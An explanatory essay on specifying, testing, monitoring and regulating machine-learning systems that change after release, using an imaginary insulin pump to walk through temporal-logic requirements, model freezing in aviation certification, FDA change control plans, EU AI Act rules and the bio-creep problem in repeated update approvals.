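NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) gives its template as scope, condition, component, "shall", timing and response. The pump requirement becomes:

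> In automatic mode, whenever glucose < 70, the pump shall immediately satisfy dose = 0.

"In automatic mode" is the scope, and "whenever glucose < 70" is the condition. The timing slot shows an ambiguity in the original English, which could plausibly mean "immediately" or "within five minutes". A pump halfway through a dose could meet one of these requirements and break the other. FRET then translates the sentence into temporal logic, a family of mathematical languages for describing what happens over time. It produces one version that refers to the past and another that refers to the future. The first is convenient for a monitor, which has only past readings.

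The main industrial example is an aircraft engine controller. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes how an industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 outline test cases. The researchers rewrote the requirements in FRETISH, and the partner's engineers reviewed the new versions in meetings and cleared up ambiguities. The researchers reported that neither side faced a steep learning curve. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) adds a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a method for grasping spent rocket stages. Both papers are by the people who did the work, so they are better evidence that the method is usable than that it prevents accidents.

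Language models can now draft such translations, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that they make errors and need careful human supervision. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), all 40 generated specifications for two smaller tasks passed every stage of checking. For etcd Raft, a program that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, none of the 20 generated specifications passed, although a handwritten one did.

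### Signal temporal logic and the robustness score

Signal temporal logic (STL) suits quantities that vary over time, such as glucose. It combines simple comparisons like "glucose ≥ 70" using "and", "or", "not" and three temporal operators. Most versions also define a robustness score, which measures the margin by which a signal satisfies or violates a formula. For "glucose ≥ 70", the score at any moment is glucose minus 70. The table defines the operators at a time *t*, where *φ* and *ψ* stand for any formulas and [*a*, *b*] is a time interval measured from *t*.

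| Formula | When it is true | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Always: G[*a*, *b*] *φ* | *φ* holds at every moment from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* | The lowest score of *φ* in that time |
| Eventually: F[*a*, *b*] *φ* | *φ* holds at one moment or more in that time | The highest score of *φ* in that time |
| Until: *φ* U[*a*, *b*] *ψ* | *ψ* holds at some moment in that time, and *φ* holds from *t* until then | For each possible moment, the lower of *ψ*'s score then and *φ*'s lowest score up to then; the highest of these results |

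*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) explains that a positive score means the signal satisfies the formula, a negative score means it doesn't, and zero is inconclusive. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

The formula G(glucose ≥ 70) means "glucose is always at least 70", and its score is the smallest margin by which any reading exceeds 70. Readings of 95, 82 and 74 have margins of 25, 12 and 4, so the score is +4. Readings of 95 and 68 have margins of 25 and −2, so the score is −2. An "eventually" formula uses the largest margin instead. For "glucose reaches at least 70 within ten minutes", readings of 64, 67 and 73 have margins of −6, −3 and +3, so the score is +3.

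The pump requirement also involves the dose, so it becomes G(glucose ≥ 70 *or* dose < 0.01). The threshold is 0.01 units rather than zero so that a stopped pump scores slightly above the inconclusive value. If the pump gives 2 units at a reading of 60, the glucose part scores −10 and the dose part −1.99, and "or" takes the higher, −1.99. If it gives 5 units at a reading of 69, the two parts score −1 and −4.99, and the result is −1. The much larger overdose gets the milder score because the calculation compares milligrams per decilitre with units of insulin as if they were the same unit. Engineers therefore have to put the two parts on a common scale of danger before they rank failures by score.

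The score for "always" also depends only on the worst moment. One reading of 68 and five hours at 68 both score −2, though the second is far worse for the wearer. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that counts total time. One of its formulas, for an artificial pancreas (an insulin pump guided by a glucose sensor), requires glucose to be in the healthy range for more than 70% of a set period. This is a more realistic target than "always between 70 and 180", which a single large meal can break.

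### One formula as requirement, oracle and monitor

Before the pump exists, its designers and doctors can debate the requirement G(glucose ≥ 70 *or* dose < 0.01) and check whether it conflicts with others. Suppose the pump must also deliver at least 0.3 units in every hour. No pump can meet both requirements if glucose stays below 70 for an hour. Tools can detect such conflicts, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* describes efficient checking of whole sets of STL requirements as an important open problem.

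Once the code exists, the formula becomes a test oracle. Engineers can run the pump's software through 10,000 simulated nights and have a machine score each one. They don't need to know the right dose for any night, because the formula identifies only doses that are certainly wrong. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) notes that algorithms can also use the scores to search automatically for a signal that violates the formula. If moving dinner an hour later lowers the score from +9 to +4, for example, the algorithm can try two hours.

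In service, the same formula becomes a runtime monitor, which scores the wearer's own readings and doses as they arrive. *A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors* (2019) treats a weakening score as movement towards a violation. For G(glucose ≥ 70), readings of 95, 82 and 74 give scores of 25, 12 and 4, so a monitor could warn the wearer before glucose falls below 70. A monitor can sometimes also reach a verdict early. If the requirement allows glucose above 180 for at most a quarter of the day, a violation is certain once the total passes 360 minutes. The online monitor in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* saved an average of 17.5% of simulation time over 100 simulated glucose records by stopping early.

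The formula contains only glucose and dose, not the model that chose the dose, so the manufacturer can use it on day 200 exactly as it did before release, however far the model has adapted. Some requirements on a learned component are much harder to write, and some that engineers can write are impossible to monitor. Deciding what the pump should do after a warning is a separate design problem.

### What executability costs

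Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued against executable specifications in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable* (1989). Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, sums up their case in four points. Executable specification languages are less expressive, so their users may have to describe a method when they want to state only a property. Proving a general property of a specification is more powerful than running individual cases. An executable specification may also produce one particular answer where several would be acceptable, and programmers may be tempted to copy its method. Finally, a program is easier to verify against an abstract specification than against an executable one that uses different data and structures.

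Their examples included sorting. An abstract specification of sorting requires the output to contain the same items as the input and to be in order. It contains no method for sorting them. Fuchs replied that a machine can run this specification almost as it stands. He wrote it in a logic language, and the machine generates rearrangements of the list and tests each until it finds one in order. He treated the whole-number square root the same way. The root of *I* is the number *R* for which *R*² ≤ *I* < (*R* + 1)². For 10, the machine tries 0, 1 and 2 without success, and stops at 3 because 9 ≤ 10 < 16.

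Fuchs reworked several other examples from their paper and found that he rarely had to add more than a way of generating candidates and sometimes an upper limit on the search. He conceded that such searches can be very inefficient. A list of ten readings, for example, has 3,628,800 possible orders, and the plain version of his sorting specification might have to try nearly all of them. He also conceded that his versions are slightly less abstract and that executability helps little when engineers verify the final program. His central argument was that engineers should use every available means of validation, including letting users try the specified behaviour for themselves, because no formal method can establish that a specification matches what people wanted.

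Hayes and Jones were right that some useful statements lie beyond any executable language. The TLA+ example from Surfing Complexity specifies a program that solves the twin prime conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Fuchs's examples were also small textbook problems. However, *agile specifications* (2009) suggests that twenty years of advances may have made some of the abstract specifications Hayes and Jones had in mind executable. Some recent evidence favours mixing abstract and executable specifications. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* reports that purely abstract specifications led to unwieldy proofs that challenged even the strongest language models, and that well-chosen executable parts helped.

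For the pump, the loss of expressive power depends on whether the specification has to simulate behavior or only check it. Finding an integer square root from its definition takes a search, but checking that 3 is the integer square root of 10 takes two multiplications. Similarly, a machine can check "no insulin below 70" on any finite record, although it can't derive a dosing rule from that requirement. The second limit is more serious. A manufacturer would most like to claim that "no possible sequence of meals, exercise and sensor errors leads the pump to give a fatal dose", but running cases can refute that claim and never establish it. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* calls its specifications "checkable, not verifiable" for a similar reason, since a machine explores them only up to a bound and compares them with finite records.

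### A wrong requirement runs as well as a right one

Liu gives the example of a spacecraft whose air system must keep oxygen between 19.5% and 23.5%. If a fire breaks out, the crew may need to lower the oxygen to put it out, but a system that meets the requirement will keep supplying it. Writing the requirement as a formula would not make this fault easier to see. The system would pass every test, and a monitor would raise an alarm when the crew lowered the oxygen to fight the fire.

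The pump requirement has a similar fault. If a wearer sleeps on the sensor, it may read 62 for seven hours while true glucose climbs from 110 to 300. The pump gives no insulin all night, the formula scores +0.01 at every reading, and the wearer wakes up ill. "Glucose" in the formula should have meant blood glucose, but the pump has only the sensor's estimate of it.

People are not good at finding such faults by reading the logic. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of STL constraints for an agent in a simple capture-the-flag game, and asked whether each set would keep the agent safe and let it finish its task. They were right 45% of the time on average. They also tended to approve what they saw, which raised their accuracy on valid specifications and lowered it on invalid ones. Familiarity with formal methods significantly affected the results. A grid game is very different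 from a medical device, but the bias towards approval is worrying because engineers review safety requirements to find out whether they are wrong.

Fuchs's case for simulation is strongest here. A doctor who saw nothing wrong with the formula might object at once to a simulated pump that gave no insulin for seven hours while the patient's blood glucose tripled. But someone would first have to think of simulating a wearer who sleeps on the sensor. Rose, writing about business software, notes that a scenario can fail because the specification is wrong or outdated, as well as because the code has a defect. No scenario fails on the night of the false low readings, so the engineers have no failure to prompt them to recheck the requirement.

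## The case for freezing the system and testing every version

The same executable requirement can be used to test every version of a product, but each result applies only to the version tested. If the imaginary pump passes 10,000 simulated nights and then adjusts its dosing model, those passes are evidence about the old model, which the patient no longer uses. Aviation regulators therefore want learning to stop before a system enters service. The manufacturer may retrain the model on its own computers, but it must assure each new version before release.

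SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft aviation standard for machine learning, states that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. On this view, having been correct in the past does not qualify a model now.

Freezing the system means fixing more than the model's weights. The draft standard treats the models and the data processing they need as one unit for assurance. In the pump, that unit would include the code that fills in a missing sensor reading, because a change to that code could change the dose even if the weights stayed the same. The hardware matters too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that under European guidance, a developer who changes the platform the model runs on must analyse the impact, and that earlier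 certification doesn't carry over automatically.

### What aviation regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". It expects developers to train models offline and introduce updates through controlled, documented changes. EASA limits this restriction to the present stage of its rules, so it may relax it later.

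The statement describes a draft, NPA 2025-07, which EASA published for comment on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the draft covers systems that assist or collaborate with people. These include systems built with supervised learning, in which the training examples come with the right answers, and unsupervised learning, in which they don't. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general rules to the existing regulations for each part of aviation.

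Freezing a model isn't enough to get it approved. Aviation grades equipment in five design assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In March 2024, before the draft rules, EASA issued non-binding guidance in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper*. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none in items at level A or B. Level B covers failures that could kill a small number of people. A medical regulator would apply different rules, but on this scale the pump's dosing model would probably be ineligible even with its nightly adjustment switched off.

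EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and more advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Reinforcement learning does not have to happen in service, because a developer can train the model in a simulator and then freeze it.

The FAA starts from individual projects rather than general rules, but it will also approve fixed models first. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such model from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. It is a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, who can ignore them. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the regulator could work out what evidence to require without exposing a flight to much risk.

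The FAA sees an advantage in frequent offline updates, because data from systems in service can quickly reveal a defect and show how urgently it needs repair. Every update needs assurance, so the agency wants methods that match the assurance work to the size of the update.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are jointly writing the draft standard so that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic can use it. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The first issue covers only supervised models that don't adapt in service, up to level C, and a later one would add techniques such as reinforcement learning. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, has given a target of 31 December 2026. *Towards On-Board Implementation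 of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), which appeared in August, still cites the 2025 consultation draft, which is weak evidence that the final version had not come out by then.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has reservations about the draft because it concentrates on the development process rather than the finished model. The agency wants evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This preference also favours freezing, because such measurements of a pump that learns every night would be out of date by the next morning.

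### From a reported defect to a new version

Suppose the manufacturer switches off the nightly adjustment and ships every pump with the same fixed model. After some months, clinics report that wearers who work night shifts are getting too much insulin before they sleep. (All figures for the pump remain illustrative.)

The manufacturer first collects records from these wearers and keeps some out of training for use in testing. Collecting records may require negotiation as well as engineering. In aviation, for example, the European Cockpit Association told Halldale that companies should use pilots' data only with the pilots' collective consent.

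The engineers then retrain the model on the old and new records together. They log the data, settings and training run behind each version, following EASA's guidance. If a pump gives a bad dose in March, they can trace it to a batch of mislabelled meals from January.

Next, the engineers run regression tests, which repeat the tests that earlier versions passed, to check whether anything has got worse. They also add new tests for night shifts. The "no insulin below 70" requirement does not need to be rewritten.

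The new version can then run in the background on pumps in use. Every five minutes it calculates a dose, which the pump records, but the wearer receives the old version's dose. Ten thousand pumps produce 2.88 million pairs of doses a day. If one pair in 10,000 differs by more than half a unit, doctors have 288 pairs a day to examine.

A background run can be misleading because the pump's doses affect later glucose readings. Say glucose is high, and the old version gives 0.3 units where the new one would give 0.5. Five minutes later glucose is still high, partly because the wearer got the smaller dose, so the new version recommends 0.5 again. Each dose looks reasonable on its own. But if the pump had delivered all of them, the insulin would have built up, and the background record can't show whether the new version would have cut its doses in time.

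The manufacturer can see how the new version's own doses affect real people only by letting some of them wear it. It might release the version to 100 wearers for two weeks, then to 1,000 for 30 days, and then to everyone. The first stage gives 33,600 hours of use. A version with one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours would probably fail three or four times in that stage, and the manufacturer could stop the release. A version with one per million hours has a 47% chance of passing both stages without a failure, although its rate is ten times the 10⁻⁷ per hour used earlier as a yardstick.

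The manufacturer also needs a way to return pumps to the old version. Each pump can keep a copy of that version, but it must carry over the record of recent insulin when it switches back. Otherwise the old version might dose again for a meal that the new one had already covered. Switching back also restores the night-shift defect, so the manufacturer may have to send another warning to wearers who work night shifts.

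### Why a small retraining needs a full retest

With conventional code, engineers can often retest only the part they changed and whatever depends on it. If a programmer rewrites the pump's menu, the earlier dosing test results remain valid as long as the dosing code doesn't use the menu code or share data with it. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a neural network can't be separated this way, because every input exercises all its neurons to some degree.

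A little calculus shows why this matters. Write the dose as *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* stands for the inputs and *w* for the weights. If retraining moves each weight *wᵢ* by a small amount Δ*wᵢ*, the dose changes by roughly

Σ (∂*f*/∂*wᵢ*) Δ*wᵢ*.

The engineers added night-shift records to correct night-shift doses. But the resulting changes in the weights apply to every input, so they can also change the doses for a wearer who works by day. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) likewise warn in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model.

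A case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. An improvement in the overall score can hide many of them. Suppose both versions of the pump go through the same 10,000 simulated nights:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,620 | 80 |
| Old version fails | 180 | 120 |

Failures fall from 300 to 200, but the new version fails on 80 nights that the old one handled safely. If those nights all belong to thin teenagers who exercise in the evening, the update has moved the danger from one group of wearers to another. Engineers therefore have to compare the versions case by case, and doctors have to judge how serious each negative flip is.

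Catastrophic forgetting is a more extensive loss, in which training on new data destroys what a model had learned from old data. For example, a toy model might have one weight, *w*, the units of insulin to give for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. The original records fit *w* = 1.0 and the night-shift records fit *w* = 0.7. If the engineers continue training on only the night-shift records, *w* moves to 0.7, and everyone else gets 30% too little insulin. If they train on equal numbers of both and minimise the squared error, *w* settles at 0.85, which is 15% too low for the original group and 21% too high for the night-shift group.

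A real network has enough weights to fit both groups, provided that its inputs distinguish them. But training on the new records alone does not penalise changes to the old behaviour. Picardi and colleagues note that developers retrain on a mixture of new and historical data to avoid forgetting. Their paper does not report how much performance a model loses without the mixture, or how much of that loss the mixture prevents, so the manufacturer would have to measure both with its own regression tests.

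### Which evidence survives retraining

Computers can easily repeat simulated nights, but a safety case also depends on expert reviews, laboratory work and sometimes a clinical trial. Developers using AMLAS, a method from the University of York, build the safety case for a learned component in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Picardi and colleagues, also at York, say current practice would require developers to repeat all six after retraining. They propose transfer assurance, in which developers work out which earlier evidence still holds and redo only the rest.

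While engineers write the safety case for the first version, they identify assumptions that could later become false and build monitors for them. For example, if a speech recogniser learned only from adult voices, they add a monitor that detects other voices. When a monitor detects a change, or a developer wants to improve the model, people who understand the safety case assess the consequences. They may restrict the system's use instead of retraining it. If they retrain it, they plan the training and assurance together to preserve as much of the old evidence as they can.

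For the night-shift update, the pump's manufacturer might sort its evidence as follows:

| Evidence for the old version | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Motor wear and sensor accuracy tests | Still holds |
| Tests of the separate code that caps hourly insulin | Still holds |
| Checks on the original patient records | Still holds if those patients resemble today's wearers |
| Calculation time on the pump's processor | Still holds if the network keeps its size and structure |
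| Tests of the model's doses | Repeat in full |
| Clinical trial of the whole pump | Open to argument |

The clinical trial affects the timetable most. If every version needs six months with 300 wearers, the manufacturer can release at most two a year. It could argue that the old trial still counts for daytime wearers because their doses have hardly changed, but it can't argue this for the night-shift wearers, whose doses it changed on purpose.

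The idea takes its name from transfer learning, in which developers keep large parts of a network fixed and retrain the rest. Picardi and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to repeat the assurance work on the fixed parts. This could save effort on data and training records, but it does not justify skipping tests of the output, because the retrained layers can turn the same signals from the fixed layers into a different dose.

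Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly assuring a model that learns in increments. They also give no guidance on when to gather more data and when to restrict the system's use. Their paper describes a process but does not test it on a real update, so it has not shown that the process saves work.

### Defects that wait for the next version

Freezing the system can leave people exposed to a defect the manufacturer already knows about. Suppose the night-shift defect causes ten dangerous episodes of low blood sugar a month, and assuring the new version takes three months. About 30 more episodes would happen during the wait. A pump that learned every night might have corrected many of the doses that cause these episodes within a week or two.

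Defenders of freezing can reply that an untested repair may be worse than the defect. Suppose a serious new fault would cause 300 episodes before the manufacturer withdrew the version. Skipping the three months of assurance would reduce expected harm only if the chance of such a fault were below 10%, and the manufacturer has little basis for claiming the chance is that low without the tests.

The manufacturer can also act before the new version is ready. It could warn night-shift wearers, lower their maximum dose before sleep or tell them to leave automatic mode. These measures work well when the manufacturer can identify the people a defect affects, but much less well when the defect seems to affect people at random. Approving some kinds of change in advance might also shorten the wait.

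### Drift, and the single patient or aircraft

Freezing a model doesn't protect it from drift, so EASA expects organisations to monitor frozen models in service. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage drift after deployment.

A fixed model makes the cause of a problem easier to find. If its results get worse, something outside the model has changed. With an insulin pump that keeps learning, a week of high glucose readings could come from an illness, a bad sensor or the pump's own adjustments the week before. But making the cause easier to find is little help to someone on a ten-day course of steroids, who will finish it long before a new version arrives.

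A more serious difficulty is that one fixed model has to serve very different people. Suppose one wearer needs 0.6 units of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and another needs 1.4. A model that gives both the average, 1.0, gives the first 67% too much and the second 29% too little. Doctors usually address this by entering each wearer's ratio as a setting.

The manufacturer could also let the fixed model use the last two weeks of readings, so that it might infer the wearer's current needs without any change to its weights. Engineers can test this design before release because the readings are an input. But two weeks contain 4,032 readings, and engineers cannot test every combination of that many. A night of false low readings could also distort doses for the next two weeks, so this design brings back some of the danger that freezing was supposed to remove.

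There is even less time when an aircraft loses part of its tail in flight. The controls no longer have the effects that the fixed controller learned in training, and the crew can't wait for a new version. Developers can train and test the controller on many kinds of damage, but only on those they think of. For any other kind, the crew would have to rely on their own flying or on a simpler backup controller. Freezing is still the safer choice if such damage causes fewer accidents than adaptation in flight would. The FAA proposes gaining experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones first, which would be one way to learn how often adaptation goes wrong.

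## The case for approving changes in advance

Freezing every version can leave wearers with a known defect while the manufacturer gathers evidence and a regulator reviews it. A regulator can shorten the wait by reviewing some changes before anyone makes them. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the results that count as a pass. If the regulator agrees, the manufacturer can release, without a new application, any change that fits the description and passes the tests.

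*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes a dilemma for regulators. Approving only locked systems limits what patients can gain from machine learning, but approving adaptive systems may expose patients to risks that develop after approval. Supporters of advance approval want to avoid this dilemma by letting systems adapt within limits that the regulator has already examined.

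### The FDA's change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed this approach in 2019, and Congress put it into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can now include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application for a device. The FDA describes the plan's three parts in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, published in August 2025, keeps all three.

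The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device must reach. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Improve the dosing" would be too vague a change for the imaginary pump. "Retrain the model on night-shift records to reduce low glucose before sleep" is more specific, but it would still need a performance target.

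The second part, the modification protocol, covers data collection, retraining, testing and release. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the change.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Suppose one planned update makes the pump dose earlier to allow for sensor lag, and another lets it use a faster sensor. Each might be safe alone, but together they would make the pump correct for a lag that no longer exists.

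The FDA illustrates the limits of approving changes in advance with a hypothetical hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. When the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer needs a new application to claim this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings needs a new application because it makes a planned change but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan.

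A plan can't change a device's intended use, and the FDA expects that most changes to the conditions or patients the device is meant for can't be made under a plan either. Changes to the plan itself will generally need review. In their summary of the current guidance, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be selling its device illegally.

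### Automatic updates and updates for one patient

A plan can cover updates that software makes automatically, such as the pump's nightly adjustments. It can also cover "local" changes, which differ between hospitals or individual patients. The manufacturer has to state which changes are automatic, how often they will happen and what conditions justify a local one. The FDA says only that it "will consider" automatic changes, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. None of the six hypothetical devices in the 2024 guidance retrains itself, so manufacturers have no worked example for a device like the pump.

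China is stricter and does not allow medical devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. If a manufacturer retrains a model on new data and its performance changes by a statistically significant amount, the new version needs review, even if it performs better. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also issued guidance on change control plans for software, which Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes as an attempt to harmonise national rules.

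Few devices have a plan so far. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found most manufacturers of AI devices did not use one between 2023 and 2025. IntuitionLabs, a commercial vendor, says that 10.2% of new clearances for AI devices in 2025 included a plan, and elsewhere puts the year's total at 295. These second-hand figures imply about 30 devices with plans. They don't show how many manufacturers have released an update under a plan, or how well those updates worked.

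The FDA has not settled how to treat devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on them and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that such devices may keep adjusting after deployment, and that the discussion paper sets no policy.

### The European Union's counterpart

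Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must put a high-risk AI system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

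*Article 43.4*, on myctrl.tools, reproduces Article 43(4), which covers systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered those changes.

It is less clear how precisely the provider must determine the changes. "The model will adapt to its wearer" probably isn't enough, because Article 43(4) refers to the system's performance as well as the changes. But the article has no equivalent of the FDA's detailed protocol. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a group of businesses complain that the definition of substantial modification is vague, although they were mainly concerned with general-purpose models.

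Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. So a provider can't satisfy the Act just by listing the changes it expects.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The second group would probably include the pump.

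### A plan for the pump

A regulator can't sensibly approve a range for each of a neural network's thousands of weights, because nobody knows which doses a given range would produce. The pump's manufacturer could instead freeze the network and let only a few settings adapt (say, three).

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| What may change | Insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, background insulin per hour, and extra insulin for high glucose |
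| Permitted range | Each setting may move by at most 3% a night and must stay within 20% of the doctor's value |
| What may not change | The network's weights, the cap on hourly insulin and the rule against insulin below 70 mg/dL |
| Test before each change | In 1,000 simulated nights, the new settings never break the rule and cause no more low-glucose nights than the doctor's settings, the last settings or the best earlier ones |
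| Return to the last version | Glucose stays below 54 mg/dL for 15 minutes, or falls below 70 on two nights in a row |
| After a return | Learning stops until a doctor has reviewed the record |

At 3% a night, a setting could reach its upper limit in seven nights. Going back one version would then undo only the last 3% change, so the pump also needs a way to return to the doctor's values.

The limits allow the manufacturer to do much of the testing before release. It can test each of the three settings at its lowest, middle and highest value, which gives 27 combinations. Simulating 10,000 nights for each combination makes 270,000 nights, which a computer can handle. The combinations between these points still need some tests, but the manufacturer no longer has to predict how a wearer's data will change a whole network.

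This plan limits how much the system can adapt. The night-shift wearers in the earlier example needed 30% less insulin with meals, but the system could make only two-thirds of that reduction. A doctor would have to change the starting value to reach the right dose.

A wearer's own record is also a poor test of a small update. Suppose glucose falls too low on 10% of nights, and an update would raise that to 15%. The manufacturer would need about 540 nights with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level. The pump changes its settings every night, so the protection comes mainly from the limits and the simulations.

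### How a run of approved updates can lower performance

If the plan also lets the manufacturer retrain the shared network, approval depends much more on each test. Most such tests allow a small loss in performance, because no finite test can show that two versions are exactly equal. These losses can build up over many updates. Researchers call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the previous one.

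In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem for software that decides whether a patient has a condition. They measured sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that the software identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it that the software correctly clears. A developer proposed a new model at each step. An acceptable update had to be better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

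They compared six approval policies and ran each simulation 50 times. In one simulation, every proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Each update was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two updates lowered both measures. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 steps, then switched between worsening and improving every ten steps. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved model.

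| Policy | What a new model must match | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Baseline | The original model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | The last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | Every model approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Every model approved so far | 77.7% | 79.9% |

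During the steady decline, Reset did worst of the policies that ran any test. Among 1,000 patients with the condition, the original model would miss 212 and the final one 285. Baseline prevented most of that loss, but in the second simulation it kept approving models worse than their predecessors, because they still compared well with a poor original.

BAC and BABR also limit errors that come from testing often. If the pump tested a barely unacceptable update every night at the 5% level, it would approve about 18 of them in a year by chance. BAC, short for "bad approval count", keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 steps at 0.2 or less. It divides an error allowance among the tests, or about 0.013 each if 15 tests share it equally. BABR increases the allowance when a new model proves clearly better than the previous benchmark.

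This caution delays good updates. In a simulation where the developer retrained one model on a growing set of data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, compared with 57.4% for the fixed model. But average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5% under BAC and 92.2% under the blind policy. BAC's extra checks would have led to more missed cases among patients treated early in the run.

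BAC also failed when the ranking of the models kept changing over time. Its final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a model that was never updated. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier error control holds only if the data distribution stays the same. This is a serious limitation, since drift is one of the main reasons for updating a device. The paper also studies policies for data that shift.

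The numbers come from simulations, some of which the researchers designed to provoke bad approvals, so they are weak evidence of how often bio-creep happens in practice. The study also left out devices that treat patients, such as the pump. But it does show that a series of tests can lead to the approval of a worse product even when each test is reasonable on its own. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave only the updates in between to an automatic policy.

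The FDA's comparison with both the original and the last version combines Baseline and Reset, but it can still let small losses add up. Suppose the pump first keeps wearers in the healthy range 70% of the time, and good updates raise this to 80%. If the plan allows each update to lose one point, ten updates that each lose 0.9 points would bring the figure down to 71%, and all ten would pass both comparisons. A comparison with the best earlier version would stop the second of these updates, because it would leave the figure 1.8 points below the best. The FDA does ask manufacturers how they will compare a new version with "previously validated versions", so a careful manufacturer could include this check in its plan.

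### Reusing the same test data

The comparisons also become less reliable if developers keep using the same test data. Even if they never train on those data, they use each result to decide which candidates to keep. After enough attempts, they may choose a model that happens to suit the test.

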